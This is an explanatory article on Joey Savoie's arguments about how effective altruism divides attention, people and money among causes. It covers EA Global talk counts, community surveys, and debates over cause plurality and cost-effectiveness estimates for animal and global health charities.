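# Joey Savoie on how effective altruism should divide its attention, people and money among causes

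## Who is Joey Savoie, and what has he written about the direction of effective altruism?

Joey Savoie is a charity founder who has long criticised effective altruism (EA) from within. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Savoie co-founded Ambitious Impact, an incubator that trains people to start charities, and led it until December 2025. Since 2018 he has argued that EA institutions focus too much on the far future and artificial intelligence, that the movement should support several leading causes instead of one, and that its groups should not drive away people who prefer another cause.

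### Effective altruism and its causes

EA took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and a few Americans who wanted to know which charities did the most good per dollar. Its members like to describe it as a question. Helen Toner's 2014 post *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* has 303 points from readers on the EA Forum's *Building effective altruism* page. Savoie's *Cause X guide* (2019) also starts from the idea that members share the question of how to do the most good rather than a particular solution.

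Savoie compared EA with communism in Clearer Thinking's *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023), a podcast interview with its host, Spencer Greenberg. He described communism as an answer, so a communist who comes to prefer libertarianism leaves and joins the libertarians. EA could in theory turn to a wholly new cause and still be the same movement. Savoie said "in theory" twice, and added that EA has its own assumptions about ethics and what counts as evidence. Most of his criticism concerns the gap between that theory and practice, since a movement can say that a question is open while its institutions act as though they had settled it.

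A cause area is a broad problem to which people or money can be directed. Savoie's 2019 guide named four established cause areas: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, existential risk from AI, and "EA meta". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. EA meta is work that supports other altruistic work, such as recruiting and fundraising. Poverty and farmed animals are near-term causes because the benefits go mainly to people and animals alive now or soon. AI risk is the largest longtermist cause. It has usually come under longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

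In the interview, Greenberg put the basic longtermist argument to Savoie. It holds that people in the far future matter as much as people today, and that there will probably be enormous numbers of them if humanity survives. Even a slight improvement in the odds of survival would therefore have an enormous expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that ten trillion people could one day live, and that a project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. That project would be worth ten million lives in expectation, far more than a charity could hope to save by handing out bednets on any ordinary budget.

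Savoie accepted the first step, that people in the far future matter, but disputed the one-in-a-million estimate. He asked which specific outcome a project depended on, how confident anyone could be of affecting it, and how earlier attempts to shape the future had turned out. He also said he holds arguments to a threshold of evidence and gives no weight to any that fall below it, however large the final number.

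That is a strong position. Greenberg had already described the usual reply to it, which is that a probability of, say, 0.1% may be half invented, but it is hard to be sure that the true figure is zero. Savoie answered that expected value is a good tool for well-understood matters and a poor one elsewhere. He put it more mildly in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, an "ask me anything" session in September 2025. He would not give up "true" expected value for anything, but in practice people only have a model of it. He discounts such models when they are uncertain because, in his experience, effects shrink towards nothing as evidence comes in. This version is easier to defend because it lowers the estimate for a speculative project without setting it at zero, though the value of a large enough future could still outweigh the discount.

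The division between near-term and longtermist causes fits AI less well than it once did. Someone who expects dangerously capable AI within a few years is worried about people alive now, and doesn't need a view about the far future. EA's own strategists have had to respond to this. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some people now saw it as a legacy movement that would fade as the separate AI safety movement grew, while others wanted it to return to "classic" causes such as global health and animal welfare. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) MacAskill proposed instead that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected issues like the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power.

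*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) discusses a grant from the movement's largest funder to an evaluator of global health charities. It argues that AI wealth, and the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon, now set the budgets for bednets and vaccination incentives.

### The EA Forum and its karma

Most of this debate takes place on the EA Forum, a public website where members post essays and readers comment and vote. A team at the Centre for Effective Altruism runs it. The Centre also runs the EA Global conferences and supports local groups. When Sarah, the Forum's manager, announced a new job in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a colleague thanked her for the backing she had won for the team inside the Centre. Savoie has made his complaints about the movement's institutions on a site that one of them runs.

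Every post and comment there has a score, called karma. Readers vote it up or down, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. A user's own karma is roughly the total for everything they have written. Savoie, who posts as Joey, had 9,877 points in 2026, and his profile lists 102 posts and 271 comments. Totals like these mean that regular readers have found him worth reading for years, but not that they agree with him. People vote for a post because it is useful or brave, or because a friend has started something, and Savoie's total includes points for job news and calls for grant applications. Scores from different years, such as 2018 and 2024, are also hard to compare because different numbers of people were voting.

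Savoie told Greenberg that his near-term outlook is more common in the movement than it appears, because the people who hold it are working in near-term fields rather than writing on the Forum or going on podcasts. He offered no figures. If he is right, Forum scores understate the support for his views, but this cannot be confirmed from the Forum itself. Surveys of members would be better evidence, and his 2018 post relied on them.

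### Founder and incubator

According to the short biography in 100&Change's *Joey Savoie*, Savoie first co-founded Charity Science, which aimed to bring effective charities money they would not otherwise have received, and then Charity Science Health, which used mobile phones and behavioural nudges to raise vaccination rates in India.

Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship in about 2018. It is now called Ambitious Impact, or AIM, and keeps the old name for its main programme. He likens it to Y Combinator, the Californian start-up incubator, but AIM starts earlier, before founders have an idea or a partner. AIM's researchers first look for charity ideas that seem unusually cost-effective. The programme then trains selected applicants for about two months, pairs them as co-founders and matches each pair with an idea. Seed grants average £100,000, and AIM keeps no control over the charities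 after that. Savoie estimated in 2023 that perhaps two of every twenty people on the programme would have started a charity anyway.

In *How to launch a high-impact nonprofit*, the handbook behind the programme, Savoie, Stadler and Shann (2021) wrote that people on their team had launched 18 charities. By January 2026, Savoie put the number of AIM charities at about 50. In the 2025 question session, he said they had reached more than a billion animals and 75 million people, but these figures don't measure how much each animal or person benefited.

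He also estimated that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly a tenth of those started by other founders in the movement. He acknowledged that part of this advantage comes from AIM's name, because some funders are keener on an AIM charity than on an identical one from elsewhere.

AIM has worked mainly in global health and animal welfare, with further charities in mental health, family planning and EA meta. In 2023 it was studying pandemic preparedness, which longtermists also care about. For 2026 it planned three rounds, none of them on AI safety. The first was for animal welfare, global health, and projects with side benefits for the climate. The second was a special round for charities that would improve philanthropy itself, and the third was for global health again.

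Savoie told Greenberg that he changes causes between rounds partly because talent in any one of them runs out fast. After starting five charities a year for two years, a mental health incubator would be comparing its twentieth-best idea with the best idea in some other field. This helps explain why he distrusts the search for a single top cause. For someone who has to find new founders and ideas every few months, the next project matters more than the average one, and the next project in a crowded field is often mediocre.

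He stepped down on 1 December 2025, when Samantha Kagel became chief executive after a search that considered more than 100 applicants (AIM, 2025). Kagel had run the incubation programme as chief programs officer for the previous year and a half.

Savoie's next venture was Elevate Philanthropy, a consultancy he announced in *My Career Plan* in January 2026. It takes on projects of 30 to 300 hours for foundations and other donors, and prefers projects whose results several donors can use. For example, if a foundation needs a system for evaluating its grants, Elevate would build it and publish the method. He expected a team of three to six people and 10 to 20 projects a year. In February he followed with *Twice As Good*, a book on practical tools for philanthropists. In *I wrote a book about philanthropy* (2026), he explained that he would rather teach methods than prescribe a solution, and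 one reader praised the book for taking no strong view on which causes donors should choose.

In this career, Savoie has repeatedly had to choose which causes receive real money and recruits, an experience many contributors to the debate lack. He also has a stake in the debate, because AIM draws founders and donors from the EA movement, and a gifted member who goes into AI safety is not available to start a charity with AIM. He indirectly acknowledged this dependence in 2025. Asked which early assumption had proved wrong, he named, among other things, focusing too much on the EA movement and building too few relationships outside it. The consultancy gives him another stake, because advisers who can talk comfortably about many causes can talk to more donors. He has described that ease as a competitive advantage.

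Savoie's stake in the question doesn't make his arguments wrong, and people employed in AI safety have the opposite stake. But his claims that rest on his own impression of the movement need support from independent data.

### The posts, 2018 to 2026

Six pieces of writing carry the argument.

- **3 August 2018**, *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*: material that passes for the movement's public face gives more room to the far future than members' own views would justify.
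- **2019**, *Cause X guide*: a survey of causes that might matter as much as the four established ones, chosen by tests such as a top-ten place in the EA survey or endorsement by two or more major EA organisations.
- **June 2023**, a post on what he calls polarizing techniques: promoting one cause or career so hard that people who decline it leave EA altogether.
- **6 November 2024**, *Expectations Scale with Scale*: funders should ask more of a project the more money it takes.
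- **11 November 2024**, *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*: the case for backing several leading causes when nobody can show that one is best.
- **14 January 2026**, *Everything is neglected*: almost any cause looks starved of money beside a richer one, so donors should compare only the options they are really choosing between.

The 2018 post drew 60 comments and 60 points, while *Expectations Scale with Scale* drew 24 comments and 180 points. A post with as many comments as points has usually started an argument. The replies to the 2018 post included some from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

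Savoie's Forum page lists twenty posts between 6 November 2024 and 2 March 2026, twelve under his own name and the rest from AIM or colleagues. They cover funding rounds, animals, global health, mental health, careers and philanthropy. None has AI in its title or as its declared subject, although AI came to dominate the movement's discussions over those sixteen months. The latest post is Elevate's first public report, on a system for evaluating philanthropic funds.

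Savoie came closest to stating his view of AI as a priority in the 2023 interview, where he placed himself nearer the "classic EA camp" of animals, poverty and measurable results, and called the drift towards longtermist causes worrying. But his complaint was about standards of evidence, and he did not say how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or how much money and talent the problem deserves. His view therefore has to be inferred from his posts about the movement, the earliest of which is about who gets to speak for it.

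## Did EA's institutions represent what its members believed?

In *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (August 2018), Savoie objected mainly that several things carrying the name of effective altruism gave newcomers the wrong idea of what effective altruists believed. He asked that the movement's public-facing material match what "a suitably broad selection of EAs" think. His example was fair trade. Someone might sincerely believe that fair trade is the best cause, and might even argue for it within EA's framework, but telling the public that EA is all about fair trade would still mislead people, because few others in the movement agree.

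An organisation could therefore be right that AI matters most and still fail Savoie's test. Commenters on the post often moved from whether organisations were representative to which causes matter most. When a reader who worked on the far future asked why anyone would prefer the near future, RandomEA (2018), in *Comment on 'Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it'*, offered ten reasons, including that near-term work gives quicker feedback. Another commenter, from the research group Rethink Priorities, doubted that anyone had shown far-future work to be more cost-effective, but was comfortable with roughly half of the movement's resources going to existential risk. That view is compatible with Savoie's complaint, since he wasn't proposing how to divide the movement's resources.

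### Four bad examples, four good ones and three remedies

Savoie's most public bad example was the *EA Handbook*, an introductory collection of essays from the Centre for Effective Altruism. He quoted a reader who counted its pages and found that AI took up 45.7% of the sections on causes. The same reader complained that over half of the animal article and over half of the poverty article, space not counted in the 45.7%, explained why one might not choose that cause, often by pointing to the far future.

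His other examples were the talks at EA Global, claims that the whole movement had plenty of money when this was mainly true of far-future work, and support for local groups. The evidence on groups was the thinnest. Savoie had heard from several people that the Centre's help went to groups that produced far-future and AI enthusiasts, but he admitted that this was hard to quantify. A member of the Centre's staff, who had helped to start a local group before the Centre offered such help, asked what the Centre controlled. Savoie replied that he knew of nobody who had been ordered not to run a group with another focus, but that funding and attention determine which groups grow, and over the years this changes what groups are like.

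He also listed four things that he thought represented members' views well: the EA Forum, the Facebook group for EA jobs, the movement's Wikipedia page and *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introductory book. Anyone could contribute to the first three, whereas one organisation chose the content of the Handbook and the conference.

To find out what members think, Savoie wanted something close to a random sample, such as the EA Survey or a poll of everyone registered on the Forum. He accepted that the views of someone who had spent five years in the movement might count for more than those of someone who had spent five days. But he warned against asking only the leaders in one city, or those a single organisation had picked.

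He then set out three possible remedies and gave the drawbacks of each:

- **A low bar for everyone.** Any group could publish its own "EA handbook", however narrow, and the most representative would spread furthest. The movement would then have no defence against the fair trade handbook.
- **A high bar for everyone.** Anything branded as EA would give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty, and would favour no single organisation. The right ratios would be hard to calculate and would change whenever a new cause arrived.
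- **Cause indifference among community builders.** Organisations whose job is to build the movement would favour no cause, and would consult one another before running events in its name. Many of the established organisations already had a favourite cause, and nobody could force them to drop it.

The clearest objection was to the 20% rule. A commenter who studied the efficiency of scientific research feared that hard rules would do more harm than good, because people disagree deeply and rationally about individual causes. The same commenter thought EA funders had not explained why their AI safety grants counted as effective research, and liked the idea of cause indifference, so the objection was not a defence of the Centre. The rule would also have fixed in place the three causes that happened to be large in 2018. When *EA Survey 2020* asked members what else should be a priority, the 442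 usable answers fell into 41 categories, with safeguarding democracy and better institutional decision-making among the most common.

### Counting the talks at EA Global

Of Savoie's examples, EA Global was the one he could measure. He added up the hours of talks, leaving out general sessions such as career advice. The conference's curator replied with a different count, which used the number of talks rather than their hours and included the general sessions.

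| 2018 talks | Savoie, hours | Savoie, share | Curator, share of all talks | Curator, share of these three causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty and health | 3 | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Animals | 4.5 | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| AI and other existential or catastrophic risks | 11.5 | 61% | 25% | 42% |

The rest of the curator's programme was 18% meta and rationality, 7% government and policy, and 14% other topics.

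Much of the gap between 61% and the curator's 25% comes from their different denominators. Counting only the three causes raises the curator's figure to 42%, which still leaves a gap of 19 points. Both counts have three animal talks (or hours) for every two on poverty, so they differ only in the share that went to existential risk.

Classification could explain some of this, because one person might count a talk on AI policy as policy and another might count it as existential risk. But even if every talk under "policy" and "other" moved to existential risk, the curator's figure would reach only 57%. The length of the talks could explain the rest. For length alone to explain the whole difference, the talks on existential risk would have to have lasted about twice as long as the others on average. Both probably contributed. Savoie also thought that many of the general sessions were really about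 existential risk, so he may have considered 61% too low. He had counted two hours of talks on animals in the far future under animals, and moving them would put far-future topics at 71%.

Savoie added that the imbalance was growing. The curator believed that representativeness had improved, and said the four conferences of 2017 and 2018 were together 20% on AI and other catastrophic risks, 15% on animals and 14% on health and development. By that count, existential risk took a larger share in 2018 than over the two years as a whole, but so did animals, and global health's share was unchanged, so the near-term causes were not declining.

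Shares of the programme also don't reflect who is speaking. One commenter recalled that the main animal welfare speaker in 2016 was a researcher on parrot intelligence who seemed to know little about even bird welfare. The curator agreed that the animal speakers in 2015 and 2016 had been poorly chosen, and said that about 25 outside advisers now helped with the programme. Readers asked twice who the advisers were, but the curator wanted to check with them before naming them, and the thread ends without a list.

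### The Centre's reply

The Handbook's editor apologised in the same discussion for not consulting more people, not making it clearer that the Centre had chosen the contents, and not finding more engaging material on poverty and animals. A new edition was on its way. *How can each cause area in EA become well represented* notes that the Handbook had three chapters on AI and one on every other cause, and credits the Centre with having addressed such problems. But the Centre was slow to do so with the Handbook, and in May 2019 a Forum member was still asking for an updated and representative guidebook.

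The Centre gave a fuller answer on 14 August 2018 in *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit* (Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, 2018). Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe wanted the movement to be cause-impartial, which means choosing causes by an impartial calculation of impact and is compatible with having a favourite. They thought the Centre's own work should mostly be useful to people whatever their cause. Some of it would be prescriptive, reflecting the Centre's best guess about what matters most, and some descriptive, reflecting what members were doing. They put the Forum and EA Global among the resources that should lean towards description.

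On EA Global, the Centre largely accepted Savoie's principle, but it did not know whom to represent. If it followed everyone who identifies with EA, it might have to work on problems that experts think unimportant. If it followed the leaders, it might ignore what most members care about. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe guessed that the Centre should combine the two in some way, but did not say how. They also mentioned that the Centre was finalising a $100,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, Savoie's organisation.

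A commenter called Sam thought the policy excellent but doubted that the Centre was following it. Staff at EA London had worried that they would need to focus more on the far future to get the Centre's money, and the Centre's website said it was more optimistic about people who shared its long-term worldview. In reply, a defender of the Centre called longtermism an emerging intellectual consensus in the movement. The copyeditor of the Centre's post objected that more people in the 2017 EA Survey had put poverty first than AI and all other far-future work combined. The defender then explained that the consensus was weighted by influence. Savoie's post was about this practice of treating influential people's views as the views of the movement.

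### Leaders, the core and the people who left

*New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (Todd, 2020) is the best statistical reply. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, started from surveys of the Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of about 30 people. Its organisers had already conceded, in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, that the 2019 event skewed longtermist and did not represent the movement. Todd asked how far the attendees' views differed from those of the movement's most committed members.

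The 2019 EA Survey asked people to rate their engagement from 1 to 5. About 450 of some 2,100 respondents chose 5, meaning they were heavily involved, for example by leading a group or working for an EA organisation. Todd compared the causes these people ranked first with how the average leader would divide the movement's resources. Leaders would on average give 54% to longtermist causes, 24% to near-term ones and 20% to meta work. Of the most engaged members, 48% ranked a longtermist cause first, 24% a near-term one and 28% meta work. When he included those who chose 4, the longtermist share fell to 43% and the near-term share rose to 33%. Among those who chose 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (about 30%) and climate change (about 20%).

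Todd concluded that the real divide was between a core of one or two thousand people and everyone newer or less involved, and he thought it reasonable to design EA Global around the core. He pointed out that asking people for their top cause is different from asking for their ideal budget. He also ran the test Savoie had asked for, using Forum members, and got a similar result.

Savoie had described the flaw in this kind of evidence two years earlier. If a conference neglects a cause, people who support that cause stop coming, and the organisers can then survey those who remain and find that the programme suits them. Suppose 100 engaged members are evenly split between near-term and longtermist causes, and 20 of those who favour near-term causes leave. Longtermists now make up 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

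Several people immediately raised this with Todd. Denise Melchin pointed out that someone put off by longtermism might report less engagement with the movement while donating as much as before. Michael Plant agreed. In a comment on the 2018 post, Plant had feared that near-term projects were "being squeezed out of EA" and expected that within two years there would be no point in taking part. Plant was still arguing in May 2020, saying that leaders' views could come to match their community's either because leaders persuaded members or because members who disagreed left. Plant's impression was that more had left than had been persuaded.

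David Moss, who had helped to prepare Todd's data, supplied the best evidence that members had changed their minds rather than left. Many survey respondents reported having switched to longtermist causes, especially AI. The views of Forum members had been fairly stable since 2017, with only a slight drift towards longtermism, so a mass departure from that group after 2017 looks unlikely. Earlier losses are harder to rule out because the older surveys asked the question differently. Jonas Vollmer knew many more people who had changed their views than people who had left. But Melchin wondered how many of these people would describe themselves as converts. She might look like one herself, but she was agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own.

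So Todd showed that the leaders and the core agreed in 2019, but not how they had come to agree. He accepted that people might be leaving, but thought this was a different problem from unrepresentative leaders. Savoie thought it was the same problem at a later stage. *EA Survey 2020* did not settle the question either. It found that people who had joined earlier were more engaged, but could not rule out that the less engaged among them had dropped out.

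### Savoie steps back

Savoie soon became a small example of his own argument. In *How have you become more (or less) engaged with EA*, Aaron Gertler (2020) asked Forum members about changes in their involvement. Savoie answered on 11 September 2020 that he was at least as focused on doing good as before, but less involved with the movement. He said this was because the movement was producing fewer ideas that led to impact, and because he perceived some hostility towards near-term causes, which he thought the most impactful. In October he added that he judged the Forum by whether he learned more per minute from it than from a good nonfiction book, and that in recent years he had done so less often.

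Others in the thread felt the same. Melchin found the community intellectually stale, as did Kerry Vaughan, who had co-written the Centre's 2018 reply and since left his EA job. Stefan Schubert disagreed. He thought EA had become more sophisticated and had fewer new ideas because the easy ones had gone. Since the thread was a call for stories of change, it isn't evidence of how common such feelings were. But it does show that involvement is a poor measure of commitment, because the founder of a charity incubator reported being less involved.

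By April 2023 Savoie was worried about how effective altruists formed their views, as well as about their institutions. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he advised them to "defer less". He said too many of them picked a thought leader to follow, including people who would have been leaders themselves if they had joined ten years earlier. If he is right, a survey of members partly measures what leaders have told them, so agreement between members and leaders is weak evidence that either group is correct.

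Savoie's 2025 remark about having focused too much on the EA movement was about his incubator's strategy. In the same session he regretted that most poorer countries lack the university groups and local chapters that prepare people to found charities, so he evidently still thought community building was worth doing.

### Open declarations

In 2025, 80,000 Hours openly shifted its focus to AI, continuing in a direction it had already taken. Todd had written in 2020 that it was better to state one's priorities directly than to attract people with climate change and global health and have them discover the "true" priorities later. At that time, 80,000 Hours still put about 20% of its effort into problems such as global health and factory farming.

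Zach Robinson, the Centre's new chief executive, announced in 2024 that it would instead stay "principles-first", promoting EA's way of thinking above any single cause. It still had to make some choices between causes, and he was frank about how it had made them. A third of the main-stage content at EA Global in 2023 cut across causes. Of the rest, 64% was on existential risk, 21% on global health and 15% on animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that it could get too much.

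Robinson also rejected the idea that the Centre should mirror surveys of the community. He argued that members have not all thought equally hard about causes, and that the Centre exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy them. He saw the community as the Centre's team, not its customers. This is a clear retreat from 2018, when the Centre wanted EA Global to lean towards describing what the community believed.

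Even so, the 2023 conference programme was close to what Todd's core would have chosen. Excluding meta work, the most engaged members in 2019 split 67% to 33% in favour of longtermist causes, and the conference split 64% to 36%, though the categories don't match exactly and the dates are four years apart. But across all respondents to the 2019 survey, support for global poverty was still more than 50% higher than support for AI.

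Spending was divided differently again. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied around 60% of the movement's money in 2021. Global health was its largest area over the decade to 2022, and AI had risen to second place by the end of that period. It gave GiveWell a billion dollars in 2026, so global health does not appear to have lost its funding. But near-term causes were short of attention, and the shortage spread to the Forum, which Savoie had praised in 2018. By 2023 AI safety was the biggest topic there.

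An open declaration answers part of his complaint. He had written of local groups that it would be one thing if an organisation were genuine about its focus, and he objected to the funding claims because they described one part of the movement as the whole. Readers are now unlikely to mistake 80,000 Hours for a neutral guide to every cause. The Centre's position is less clear-cut. It publishes its shares and gives its reasons, but its largest conference still carries the name of the whole movement.

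Candour does less about the problem of people leaving EA. In a survey taken after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, 39% of members said they had become less engaged over the past year, and 29% said they had become more engaged. Of those who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA, 16% said an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important one. The survey reached only people who were still filling in EA surveys, so it may have missed many who had already left.

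Robinson saw the same danger in surveys of a leaders' meeting. He wrote that the results can justify more attention to existential risk, and that this attention then shapes the next invitation list. He hoped to run more events on animals and global health, but most of the Centre's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from emerging technologies. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's grant on a conference purely about animal welfare.

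## Should the movement back one cause or several?

In *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization* (2024), Savoie argued that most of the charity world ranks causes far too little, while effective altruists often rank them too much. He proposed that the movement support about five top causes and about five top career paths. He thought this would do the most good in the long run and suit how little anyone knows.

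### The case for several causes

Savoie's main reason was that nobody can show which of the leading causes is best. Changing a single number in a cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates the good done per unit of money, might change which cause ranks first, and so might asking a different group of experts. Research can settle some disputes, such as how long the benefits of cognitive behavioural therapy last. It is less likely to settle the question of when a life is worth bringing into existence, which partly determines the choice between saving lives and treating depression.

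Savoie compared causes to charities. GiveWell wants to do as much good as possible and still recommends several charities, because the differences between them are small and each can use only a limited amount of money. The comparison supports his case only if the differences between causes are also small, which is the point in dispute.

His practical reasons come from running an incubator. A new charity needs founders, an idea and funding, and each is limited within any one cause. If AIM launched ten animal charities a year, Savoie doubted that the weakest two would be nearly as good as the best two. He suspected that beyond three to five launches a year in one area, new charities would compete for staff, money and mentors. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he applied the same reasoning to a donor with $100 million for mental health. He said the first $10 million would do much more good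 per dollar than the other $90 million.

People also differ in what they can do well and care about. A movement with several causes has greater absorbency, meaning it can make good use of more people. Savoie added that people working on different causes learn from each other, and said AIM's animal charities had benefited a lot from working alongside its global health charities. He thought this would justify close contact between fields even if one cause were clearly best. But contact takes fewer resources than a full programme in each field, so this is a weaker reason to back several causes than the limits on talent.

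### Looking for cause X

Savoie's remaining reason was that the best cause, which effective altruists call cause X, may not be on anyone's list yet. He pointed out that the movement had arrived at its causes through history and circumstance, and had never gone through every problem that causes more than ten million DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) to see which deserved more time. He thought a movement that had spent years on one cause would rarely abandon it, while a movement with several could more easily add another.

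In *How to get a new cause into EA* (2018), Savoie told advocates of new causes to spend substantial time on them and to offer a specific intervention for comparison. For his *Cause X guide* (September 2019), he chose 15 candidate causes: five from the EA survey's top ten, five endorsed by major EA organisations, and five from Forum posts with at least 50 upvotes.

The list included mental health, climate change, nuclear war, invertebrates, immigration reform and coal fires. Savoie said some posts about cause X had influenced his organisation's decision to work on mental health.

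All three methods measure support that a cause already has, so they cannot find a cause that nobody has noticed. Savoie defined cause X as anything the movement neglected that might matter as much as its four established causes. One commenter objected that this weakened the definition. Under the stricter version, which the commenter took from MacAskill, only two of the 15 causes seemed to qualify: invertebrates and moral circle expansion, which means extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. The others already had people working on them full-time or would not sound crazy to the average person. Savoie's looser definition is still useful to a movement looking for a fifth cause, but his guide is a weak test of whether pluralism helps people discover unknown ones.

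### Ten launches

To illustrate the incubator argument, suppose an incubator can launch ten charities. In cause A, the best charity would be worth 10 units of good, the next 9, and so on down to 1. In cause B, the charities would be worth 6, 5, 4 and so on.

Launching ten charities in A produces 55 units, while launching seven in A and three in B produces 49 + 15 = 64, the most any split can produce. Each charity in A is worth more than the charity of the same rank in B, but the incubator still gains by replacing A's three weakest, worth 3, 2 and 1, with B's three best.

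Now suppose that B's charities are worth only a hundredth as much. The split produces 49.15 units, less than putting all ten in A. Putting all ten in A is already the best choice once A's best charity is more than ten times as good as B's best, because A's tenth charity is then better than any in B.

Savoie acknowledged that his argument holds only for causes of comparable value. He accepted that if one cause were thousands of times better than the others, its tenth-best charity might still beat the best charity elsewhere, but he considered claims of so large a gap "bold and unsupported".

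The faster value falls within a cause, the larger the gap between causes can be before the argument fails. If the tenth animal charity found no long-term funding and closed, it would be worth almost nothing, and a first charity in a far weaker cause could still do more good. Savoie expected many of the ten to fail to find such funding. But Vasco Grilo, a commenter who publishes cost-effectiveness estimates on the Forum, asked why AIM could not give its animal charities larger seed grants instead of starting more of them. If a few charities could use the extra money well, the shortage of founders would be a weaker reason to turn to another cause.

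### Which causes can be ruled out

Savoie did not want the movement to support everything. He wrote that it may be hard to tell from a distance which of two mountains is taller, but it is easier to tell a mountain from a hill. He thought people could often eliminate 90% of the options without making any controversial assumption. His examples range from easy comparisons to nearly impossible ones.

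| Comparison | What it assumes | Savoie's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two malaria charities | Saving a life counts equally in each country | Pick the best one to three |
| Donkey sanctuaries and other animal charities | A donkey does not matter vastly more than a cow | Rule out the sanctuaries |
| Health charities that all use DALYs | DALYs are a fair common measure | Trust a short list like GiveWell's |
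| Raising incomes and improving health | An exchange rate between money and health | Preferably keep two lists |
| Shrimp welfare and malaria bednets | Views on shrimp sentience, and on strong evidence against high estimates | Support the best of both |

GiveWell averages the views of donors, recipients and staff on how to value income and health. Savoie imagined a similar evaluator that valued income four times as highly as GiveWell does and reached different but still compelling recommendations.

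He also answered people who would back their best guess even if they were only 51% sure of it, doubting for the practical reasons above that this would produce more expected value. He asked how people would want others to give if they might have been anyone, with anyone's ethics and view of evidence, and pointed out that most people's values have changed over time. In the Clearer Thinking interview he had described a "moral parliament", in which each ethical view gets seats according to how plausible it seems. The majority in this parliament often makes small concessions because they can matter a great deal to a minority.

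He admitted that stopping at five was fairly arbitrary, but preferred an arbitrary line to having no ranking or no plurality.

### Plausible assumptions, careers and funders

James Snowden agreed with almost all of the post, including more pluralism in career choices and in dividing resources among farmed animals, global health and global catastrophic risks. Snowden was less sure about this for charities that deliver health programmes directly, where comparisons mean more and money moves easily between options. After spending some time with the cost-effectiveness analyses, Snowden found it very hard to make therapy look more cost-effective than bednets in places with a lot of malaria. Snowden also wanted someone to argue that income deserves four times the weight, rather than just call it plausible.

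Snowden worried in general about combining "plausible" assumptions that nobody defends as a best guess. If four assumptions each overstate a charity's value by a factor of two, the final estimate is 16 times too high, even though no single assumption looks absurd. This is a good objection to Savoie's middle cases, since reasonable people can disagree about the value of income without every exchange rate being equally likely.

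The commenter tlevin accepted that movements and large funders gain from variety, but thought people underrate specialising as individuals. Tlevin argued that working at the frontier of a field brings high returns, and that two half-time jobs in different causes are unlikely to beat one full-time job. The commenter also applied this to donations, because people judge giving opportunities better in their own field. Savoie would mostly agree, since he had said in 2023 that he wanted AIM's charities to commit fully to their causes, and that individuals planning a long career could benefit from choosing one cause.

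David Nash doubted that a "bigger EA tent" would attract more money, since organisations with one cause seem to raise much more than those with several. Nick Laing, who had suggested the bigger tent, replied that organisations should mostly stick to one cause, but that he wanted people in the movement to show more grace towards each other's causes. A movement can support several causes even if each of its organisations works on only one, so Nash's observation is mainly a problem for organisations that try to serve the whole movement.

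### Grilo's numbers and Savoie's discounts

Grilo denied that the leading causes are comparable. Grilo estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages are 462 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and that the Shrimp Welfare Project is 64,300 times as cost-effective. Grilo asked Savoie what he would change in these analyses to bring the best animal work below three times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. The thread contains no reply from Savoie.

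*Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* explains how such an estimate works for broilers, the chickens raised for meat. The estimate multiplies the years of chicken life that a dollar affects, 15 in this case, by the improvement in each year. To compare chickens with people, Grilo also needs the chickens' welfare range, the gap between the best and the worst that an animal can feel at a given time. The 462 figure uses Rethink Priorities' median estimate for chickens, 0.332 of the human range.

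The comparison depends heavily on that number. Rethink Priorities had 12 models of it. Cage-free campaigns are 2.44 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities under the model that counts neurons, and 185 times as cost-effective under the model with the next lowest result. Grilo concluded that people who prefer human causes have to be extremely confident in the neuron model or something like it. Laing objected that most of the models give different weights to the same evidence about behaviour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Grilo answered that two models that use neither behaviour nor neuron counts give even higher figures. Putting a 10% weight on just one of them would keep cage-free campaigns at least 78 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

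Grilo is right that one low model among several high ones hardly moves the average, but Savoie distrusts the estimates that go into it. In a comment written before the plurality post, he said he would cut a weaker estimate more than tenfold even if it came from the same organisation and used similar methods, and perhaps a thousandfold or more if the organisations and methods differed.

If their estimated cost-effectiveness is cut a thousandfold, cage-free campaigns are 0.46 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but the Shrimp Welfare Project is still 64 times as cost-effective. The shrimp estimate would have to be cut more than 64,000-fold to fall below GiveWell's top charities.

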